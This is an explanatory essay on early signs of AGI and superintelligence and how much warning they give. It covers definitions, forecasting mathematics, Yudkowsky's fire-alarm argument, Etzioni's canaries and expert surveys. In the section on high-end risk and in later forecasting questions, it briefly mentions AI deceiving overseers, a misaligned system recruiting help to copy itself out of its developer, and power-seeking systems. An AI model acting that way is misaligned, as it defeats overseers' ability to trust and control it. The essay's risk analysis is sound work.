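# Early signs of AGI and superintelligence in present AI systems, and how far they allow extreme risks to be reduced in time

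## What AGI, ASI and a precursor are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all domains, and on strict definitions it exceeds even large organised groups of experts. Both terms describe a level of ability, however a machine reaches it, and researchers disagree about where that level lies. Some of the gravest dangers from AI, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control, may come with systems more capable than today's, and preparing for them takes time. Researchers therefore look in present systems for precursors, which are observable things that tend to come before AGI or ASI and make its arrival within some period more likely.

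The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it popular among computer scientists from 2001, when the idea was still a fringe interest. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Goertzel as saying that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase".

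OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, still expects AGI to be two to three years away, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. It is hard to tell how much these men disagree about what current systems can do, rather than about the definition of AGI.

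### Three accounts of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a grid in place of a single threshold for AGI. The grid rates systems on generality, the range of tasks they can do, and performance, how well they do those tasks compared with people. The ratings depend only on what a system can do, so it needs neither consciousness nor human-like thought. A system that could do the work qualifies even if law or caution keeps it out of use.

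| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through a computer |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | none |
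| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. They compare a system's written English with that of literate, fluent adults and, by the same rule, its programming with that of programmers. A level describes the minimum performance a system reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated them Emerging overall.

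OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage that wages and prices already exist to measure it. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it. They place OpenAI's definition near Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent AGI, which fits most other definitions. OpenAI's later statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps the benefit of AGI as the company's mission but does not define AGI.

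Some definitions of AGI are based on its economic results. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two such thresholds: $100 billion in profits, and growth in world output of 10% a year. Neither is useful for early warning, because AGI would already have spread through the economy by the time it was reached. METR prefers a test of ability, which is the automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months.

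The third account sets a low bar for AGI and a very high one for ASI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines an AGI as a system that is roughly as intelligent as a single person and performs at the human median on most cognitive tasks. The report equates this with Competent AGI, but the match is loose because the grid compares a system with skilled adults. It adds that present models already exceed people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

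Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group and might need a tenth of the time. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a group free to use any future tool could always match an ASI by building one first. On the 2023 grid, by contrast, an ASI needs only to outperform every individual human. Genewein and colleagues also recognise a system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks but never exceeds them, which they would place between AGI and ASI.

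These distinctions have blurred in ordinary use, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. But a system's breadth and its level of performance vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because generality was the essential part. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but doesn't reliably solve it has breadth without enough performance. Their reply seems better for anyone concerned with risk, because what a system can do to the world depends on whether its attempts succeed. On either view, a warning that AGI is three years off means little unless its author says which people the system would match and on which tasks.

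### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways progress could continue past the human level. Scaling would continue the past decade's approach of using larger models, more data and more computing power. A paradigm shift would bring a different design or way of learning to replace the present method, in which developers train a large network to predict human-made data and then refine it. Group agency would arise if many AGI systems, organised like a firm or a market, could together do what none could do alone. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build more capable successors, which would then do the same.

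The routes can run side by side, and a gain on one may speed up another. Genewein (2026) sets out the same four in the November essay *What comes after AGI?*. The routes differ a good deal in how well anyone can forecast them, and only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms come to need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". How that growth turns into ability is much less certain.

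They also raise the possibility that the line between AGI and ASI is thin. If developers ran millions of human-level systems at many times human speed, the systems together might well count as superintelligent, even though no single copy would be more intelligent than a person. AGI would then be the most important precursor of ASI, and perhaps precede it only briefly.

### What makes something a precursor

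*Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, sets out a method for finding early signs. Experts first name milestones that AI might pass on the way to transforming society. Together they then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to those it helps make possible. Milestones that underpin several others are called "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air, and should be watched most closely. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) develops the same method as an aid to governance.

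The word "precursor" covers more than a junction on such a map. Something is a precursor of AGI if it meets three conditions:

- People can observe it now, in systems that exist.
- It comes earlier than AGI. A sign that appears on the same day gives no warning.
- It raises the probability that AGI will arrive within a stated period.

The last condition includes a period because it would be almost useless without one. Someone who is already sure that AGI will come one day cannot become surer by seeing a sign, but the sign can change their estimate of the chance that it comes within the next three years, or the next ten. In symbols, S is a precursor of AGI for the period T if P(AGI within T | S) is greater than P(AGI within T), where the bar means "given that one has seen".

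How much a sign should raise the estimated probability of AGI depends on how often the sign appears when AGI is coming and how often it appears when AGI is not. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of AGI within three years, so that AGI arrives in 20 of 100 possible worlds. If a sign appears in 90% of the worlds where AGI arrives and in 30% of the others, it appears in 18 of the 20 worlds with AGI and 24 of the 80 without. AGI arrives in 18 of these 42 worlds, so a forecaster who sees the sign should raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%.

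If the sign still appeared in 90% of the worlds with AGI but now appeared in 80% of those without, it would appear in 18 worlds with AGI and 64 without. The probability of AGI given the sign would then be 18 out of 82, or about 22%. The forecaster would learn almost nothing from seeing the sign, even though it precedes AGI nine times out of ten.

| Sign appears in ... | Chance of AGI after seeing it | Chance of AGI after looking and not finding it |
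|---|---|---|
| 90% of worlds with AGI, 30% of those without | about 43% | about 3% |
| 90% of worlds with AGI, 80% of those without | about 22% | about 11% |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 3 in one case and 1.125 in the other. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 4 (20%) into odds of 3 to 4 (about 43%).

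The absence of the weak sign almost halves the estimate, from 20% to 11% (right-hand column), while its presence barely changes it. It would therefore be reasonable to track such a sign for reassurance, but a mistake to treat its appearance as an alarm.

Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. Two signs of the 90-and-30 kind would raise the estimate from 20% to about 69% if they were independent within each sort of world, meaning that seeing one there does not change the chance of seeing the other. Signs are often not independent. For example, if two test scores both rise whenever developers train a larger model, the second score mostly repeats the evidence from the first. If two signs always appear together, the second adds no evidence, and the estimate stays at the 43% reached after one sign.

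All these percentages are judgments, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to count. The percentage for worlds without AGI needs the most care. When a new model does something striking, the strength of the evidence depends on whether a system far from AGI would do it too. That is harder to judge than whether a system close to AGI would do it.

### Necessary steps, causes and correlates

Precursors can be linked to AGI in different ways, and the type of link determines what we can conclude from a precursor and how we can respond to it.

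A necessary step is one that AGI requires. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as one, along with knowing when to ask a person for help. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach is insufficient for AGI, and list continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training, among the things it lacks. AGI has not arrived while a necessary step is missing, but it may still be near, because developers could take that step next year. Once taken, a necessary step can still be a weak sign that AGI is near, if it could equally well come a decade before AGI.

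People can also mistake an ability for a necessary step towards AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but aren't a prerequisite for AGI, although they allow that a body might prove necessary on some paths to it. If they are right, an observer who waited for a system to pass the cooking test could miss the arrival of AGI.

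A cause brings about the later event or makes it happen sooner. The clearest example is AI that improves AI. AGI may not require it, since human researchers might get there without much help from machines. But where it occurs, it is evidence that AGI is closer, and it also shortens the time that remains. Genewein and colleagues find weak forms of it already in AI-written research code, AI-assisted chip design and programs such as AlphaEvolve, which discovers new algorithms. They leave open whether this feedback loop will accelerate or stall, because experiments still take time and computing power, and nobody yet knows how to evaluate results as quickly as the loop would need.

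Other signs are mere correlates, which rise with progress towards AGI because something else drives both. A score on a standard test is usually a correlate. Better training raises both general ability and the score, so the score is a good guide until developers start to train for the test. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize, which makes a well-known set of interactive puzzles, warns that a near-perfect result on them would not prove AGI.

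The difference between a cause and a correlate matters when someone intervenes. Slowing the automation of AI research would delay AGI, at least on that route, whereas withdrawing a test or making it harder would change the score without changing when AGI arrives. An observation can also belong to more than one kind. For example, skill at programming is a step towards automating AI research and also a correlate of general progress.

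Milestones and thresholds resemble precursors. A milestone is an achievement that people regard as important, but it may be little evidence of what comes next. Deep Blue played chess at the Exceptional level in the 1990s, and a forecaster who took that as a sign of AGI within a few years would have been wrong. A threshold is a level at which somebody has decided in advance to act, for instance by adding safeguards. People can choose a threshold well or badly, whereas a precursor is a fact about systems and their likely successors.

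The last kind of warning is the first serious accident. It may well change minds, and it may be real evidence of how dangerous present systems are, but by then harm has already happened. A small accident is also not guaranteed to come before a very large one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats severe risks separately because it would be unacceptable to wait for such harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them.

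### High-end risk and lead time

High-end risk is the risk of extreme harm. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "severe harm" for incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and they sort its sources by who or what is at fault.

In misuse, a person deliberately instructs an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself acts in ways that it knows its developer did not intend. For example, it might confidently give overseers answers that it knows are false but that survive their scrutiny. In a mistake, neither the person nor the system intends harm. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and correcting any single one of them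 would not have prevented it.

Real cases can mix these sources of harm. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the developer's computers. Developers can also do more about some sources than others. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works against mistakes. They consider structural harm largely beyond a developer's reach, since preventing it often requires new norms or institutions.

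METR notes that pre-AGI systems could pose the same kinds of risk as AGI, to a lesser degree. Its examples include help with biological weapons and large-scale hacking. Searching only for signs of AGI would miss part of the danger, because a system can have a hazardous narrow skill while still being mediocre at most other things.

Lead time is the time between detecting a sign and the arrival of the development it points to. It matters more for extreme risks than for ordinary ones because society usually learns safety from experience, and an extreme harm could be unbearable or impossible to recover from. Shah and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting need to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would make them necessary. Cremer and Whittlestone add a democratic reason for seeking early warning. The effects of AI may be too great to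 govern after they occur, and early warning gives the people who will live with them time to influence the technology.

How much warning is enough depends on how long the response takes. Suppose evaluators need three months to confirm a sign of AGI, governments and companies need three more to agree on a response, and engineers need six to put it in place. The sign must then appear at least a year before AGI. Suppose it appears when AGI is still a tenfold increase in effective compute away. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that increase would take about a year. If AI systems then tripled the pace of progress, it would take four months, and an equally accurate sign would give two thirds less warning.

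Shah and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible and say that it would leave very little calendar time to notice and react. They also assume that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that AI systems' abilities make no large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. This gives some reason to expect early signs, but they state that it places no limit on how fast progress may be in calendar time. They therefore favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to present training methods. Such preparation shortens the time needed to respond, which helps as much as an earlier sign would.

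It may help more, because early signs tend to be weak. A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence usually gets it, but then has less time to act on it. OpenAI's charter addresses a version of this trade-off. The company feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The stronger of the two signs above would not meet that condition, because it raises the estimate to only 43% over three years.

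## Whether any early sign of AGI can be relied on

Waiting for stronger evidence of AGI makes sense only if that evidence will arrive in time and people will recognise it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that this won't happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His essay responds to people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed starting when it was closer.

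### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. People in a group watch each other to judge whether there is an emergency, while everyone is trying to look calm.

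A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky allows that there may be smoke before AGI, meaning evidence that people can argue about, but expects no alarm. The case rests on five premises:

1. Experts often think a breakthrough is decades away when it is very close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years after that.
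2. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the field know. Everyone else judges from average knowledge.
3. Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimates that one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
4. Most confident statements that AGI is far away do not come from any model of how AI progresses.
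5. No event short of AGI itself will settle the question, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than it had looked.

Yudkowsky concludes that no sign will ever make it common knowledge that AGI is ten, five or two years away. In his view, people who wait for such a sign will wait until it is too late to help much, and they can infer almost nothing from its absence about how long they have. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today.

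### How well the premises hold

Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong, and experts have also erred in the other direction. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how promises about autonomous cars kept slipping, citing Elon Musk's prediction that Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road within a year. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, so such a forecast is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Brooks's example doesn't refute this, but Yudkowsky's argument is only a reason to ignore confident statements that AGI is far away, not a reason to think it is near.

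A forecaster can also be surprised without having made a mistake. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect twenty more rolls at every point, including just before the last one, as a reader's comment under the essay points out. Whether AGI is like this depends on the route to it. If it depends on a missing idea, someone could find that idea on any day, without warning. Scaling is easier to track because people can measure how fast computing power grows, though they don't know how much AGI would need.

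The fourth premise has the weakest evidence. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking any dishes. The other said that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and within months it rose to about 70%. But the prediction seems to have held, since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 71%. So at least one panellist had a usable sense of how fast the field was moving.

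Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked a nearly identical question about every task, said 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks the first group gave the answer that sounded respectable. Commenters suggested instead that this group had first estimated when several single occupations would be automated, each harder than the last, and so put "all occupations" even later. On either explanation, the figures are little help in predicting when AGI will come.

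Yudkowsky's claim about embarrassment now looks only partly right. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against fears of AGI until the end. Instead, people can now say publicly that AGI is near or already here, as Hassabis and Brockman do. But no single event made this acceptable, and the two men still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

So the claim that no sign exists should be assessed separately from the claim that no sign will produce agreement. Yudkowsky defends only the second, and he treated AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go as real evidence that existing methods would generalise further than expected. The second claim has held up so far, so continuing disagreement is only weak evidence that AGI is not close. Suppose again that a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance within three years, so that it arrives in 20 of 100 equally likely worlds.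 If experts would still be arguing in 19 of those 20 worlds and in all 80 of the others, their disagreement lowers the estimate only to 19 out of 99, or about 19%.

People may also be able to reach agreement in advance. Another commenter observed that we react to fire alarms because schools drilled us as children. An arbitrary advance in AI could serve as an alarm if governments and companies had decided beforehand how they would respond to it. Yudkowsky doubts that institutions that ignore a distant danger would respond well to a nearer one, but this is a doubt about the institutions rather than the signs.

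### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020). He proposed several "canaries", or signs that would warn of human-level AI. He excludes the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because he thinks a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He also excludes victories in games, because people do most of the framing of the problem.

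| Canary | What counts as its collapse | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A machine turns an aim into a plan for learning, sets its own targets, gathers and labels data, and uses feedback | Partly collapsed. AI agents plan and run machine-learning experiments, mostly towards goals that people set |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations | Partly collapsed. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas |
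| AI doctors | Matching human doctors across a wide range of tasks, such as interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues | Partly collapsed. Chatbots can do much of the talking and reasoning, but human doctors still do the job as a whole |
| Limited Turing test | An assistant such as Alexa holds a substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Collapsed. Ordinary chatbots do this |

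Etzioni said that when a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and to decide what AI must never be allowed to do. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online reply, argues that this is inconsistent because a machine that could do everything a doctor does would need such general ability that AGI could not be far behind, so a better canary would leave less time to prepare. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, another early response, likewise argues that if the time between the canary's collapse and AGI is short, people should start worrying much sooner.

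The dialogue canary allows a rough check of how much warning such signs give. If it collapsed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Hassabis's forecast implies a lead time of six or seven years, and Brockman's claim that AGI is already here implies less than four. Neither is negligible, but few people in 2022 treated ChatGPT's release as the start of a countdown, and Etzioni had not said how long "ample" was or who should do what once a canary collapsed.

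The other early signs have appeared gradually, so they are hard to date. Whether self-driving cars have reached human level depends on whether we judge them by their safety on the streets they serve or by their ability to drive anywhere. Progress in driving may also be held back by factors unrelated to intelligence, such as expensive sensors or cautious regulators, in which case AGI could arrive before cars reach human level.

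### Maps of which abilities depend on which

Etzioni's list was one researcher's judgment. Cremer and Whittlestone would replace it with their map of milestones, drawn by a group of experts. Suppose the experts think an AI system must remember its past work before it can run a long project, learn a new job or manage other workers. The memory milestone then has three arrows leading out of it. It is a canary because progress there would bring several other abilities closer. Unloading a dishwasher might have no outgoing arrows, which would make it a poor guide to what comes next, however impressive it was.

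Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and illustrate it with two examples, one on uses of AI that could undermine democracy and one on progress towards "high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI. The examples show that the method can produce candidate early signs, but not that those signs appear before the developments they are meant to predict.

The obvious danger is that an arrow is wrong. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, so their map would have had an arrow from general reasoning to chess. IBM's Deep Blue then won without general reasoning. If the arrows are written down, experts can at least see which one to remove when a system gains an ability without the supposed earlier step, whereas someone working from intuition may never notice the mistake.

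### Conditional trees

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named earlier events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate substantially.

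The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. After a quick first round shortened the list, eight superforecasters and eleven experts rated the remaining questions, although each expert saw only a few. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%. The study was about extinction, so its best signs are not necessarily precursors of AGI.

A question is useful if its answer would move the forecaster a long way and if the surprising answer is reasonably likely. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two in a "value of information" (VOI). Call the earlier event c and extinction U:

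VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D[p, q] = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Someone who is already almost certain whether extinction will happen can't learn much from any question. The study therefore divides each value by the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. If the person's starting probability of extinction is q, this maximum is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

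One superforecaster's answers show how the calculation works. This person put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or similar parts of life. If that happened, the extinction estimate would rise to 10%. Cases where it happens therefore make up half of the total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if it did not happen. The formula gives the question a value of 0.00198 out of a maximum of 0.00791, so learning the answer would resolve about 25% of this person's uncertainty.

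The highest-ranked questions in each group were the following, with the average share of the maximum value.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | no rating |
| By 2030 AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
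| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050 developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070 no AGI exists that experts consider aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2070 spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

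These averages are fragile. The superforecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant. Still, the method's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the usual alternative, popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

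The ranking is rather discouraging for early warning. A million deaths would be informative, but they would not be an early sign. The experts found the questions for 2040 to 2070 far more informative than those for 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.6%. The arrival of human-level AI by 2040 would hardly change the superforecasters' view of extinction, while the experts ranked it among the most useful things they could learn. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about agreement, because the two groups could watch the same event and still draw different conclusions.

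None of the questions in the table has reached its date. One of the original 75 falls due in 2026, and it requires two of three things:

- At least three review articles that AI systems generated alone have appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, is in the top half.
- At least three apps that AI systems wrote alone are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of top mechanical engineering authors say that they could not do their current research without AI.

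Much will turn on the word "alone", since a person usually sets the task and checks the result.

A question about deception may already be settled, although its deadline is 2030. Its summary describes a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading laboratory's AI behaved deceptively, but its full text also counts a leading laboratory's public report that one of its own advanced systems did so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such findings from tests of their models, so on a literal reading the answer is yes. The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance and said on average that it would roughly triple their estimate of the risk of extinction, but they were probably imagining something worse than deception in a laboratory test.

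### What would change AI researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put similar questions to people who build AI. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about AI systems that automate AI research, and whether such automation would lead to recursive self-improvement. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

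In twenty-two of the interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. Coding came up most often, eight times, though the study counts it together with long autonomous work. "Existence proofs", single demonstrations that something is possible even if the system can't yet do it reliably, came up five times. The length of task that AI can complete came up in four interviews as a measure to follow. Productivity growth and the measured speed-up of researchers came up three times each.

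Some answers were precise enough to check. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a software library that much AI research uses. A doctoral student wanted AI to invent a new way of refining trained models and confirm that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A nonprofit researcher would have taken notice if an AI system trained a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help.

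One company researcher projected that if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, five more doublings would bring it to tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. That would happen in about spring 2027, and METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026 suggests that progress is at least on schedule. In 2017 Yudkowsky complained that people who made confident claims about AGI had no short-term predictions ready, but they now have them for task length.

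The counts are a weak guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Most of those invited did not take part, the interviewers recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and one author developed the categories alone. The eight mentions of coding may also understate agreement, since the conversations were open and a participant who never raised coding might have agreed that it mattered.

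The study is more relevant to Yudkowsky's other premises. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If they are right, the best-informed people will see the signs first and outsiders may not see them at all, as the premise about peak knowledge implies.

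Embarrassment also depended on the workplace. A doctoral student said anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", whereas company researchers said their leaders encouraged such talk. This encouragement doesn't show that the companies are right, because believers in rapid progress are more likely to join them, and sceptics in the study noted that companies that depend on investors have a motive to exaggerate.

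### Why passed milestones lose their force

Even researchers who work on these systems expect some milestones to disappoint. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that reaching a threshold people have set for AI in the near term may turn out to be "not that big of a deal". An old complaint in the field is that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, which enthusiasts regard as moving the goalposts.

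Yudkowsky gives a reason why people may be honest when they take a task less seriously as a sign of AGI after a machine masters it. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a machine could find a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Observers learned a little about progress in AI from Deep Blue's victory and a good deal about chess, which a computer could play at the highest level with methods that did not carry over to other problems. They therefore had good reason to take chess less seriously as a sign of AGI.

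People could use the same reasoning to dismiss any achievement, so it needs some check. One check is to look at how the system works. Yudkowsky concluded from the description of AlphaGo that its methods were much more general than Deep Blue's, which made its victory better evidence. Etzioni credited the people who designed AlphaGo, and noted that its successor AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. Later systems could settle this disagreement. Today one language model can resolve Winograd schemas, hold a conversation and write software, though nobody built it separately for each task. Each of these tasks may still have been easier than it looked, but it is much harder to believe that a narrow trick explains the model's success at all of them.

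An objection to a test is more credible if it was made before a machine passed the test. One commenter on the reply to Etzioni wrote that human-level accuracy on Winograd schemas would not be very impressive, because developers could tailor systems to such a rigid format. Language models had not yet reached that level, so the remark can't have been an excuse for dismissing their success. A critic deserves less trust if they praise a test and find its flaws only after a machine has passed it, especially if their estimate of when AGI will arrive never changes.

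Writing the test down beforehand helps, but a forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the further it drifts from the danger it stands for. The question about deception, for example, is precise enough to answer, but a laboratory report can now satisfy it without the damaging incident that made the question important. Forecasters who said in 2023 that a yes would triple their estimate, but have since left it unchanged, may well have a good reason, and because they gave a number in advance, others can ask them for it.

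## How broad and how deep present abilities are

Breadth is a more direct sign of AGI than depth, because an AGI must match people across most cognitive tasks. A single model that can resolve pronouns, hold a conversation and write software has some breadth. Depth, meaning how far a system surpasses people at a particular task, is more relevant to ASI. Breadth is harder to measure because evaluators have to test many kinds of task, while one hard problem can reveal depth.

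### A score for breadth

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at remembering word lists are also good at remembering stories, the two tasks probably draw on a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%.

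| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
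| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
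| Total | | 27% | 57% |

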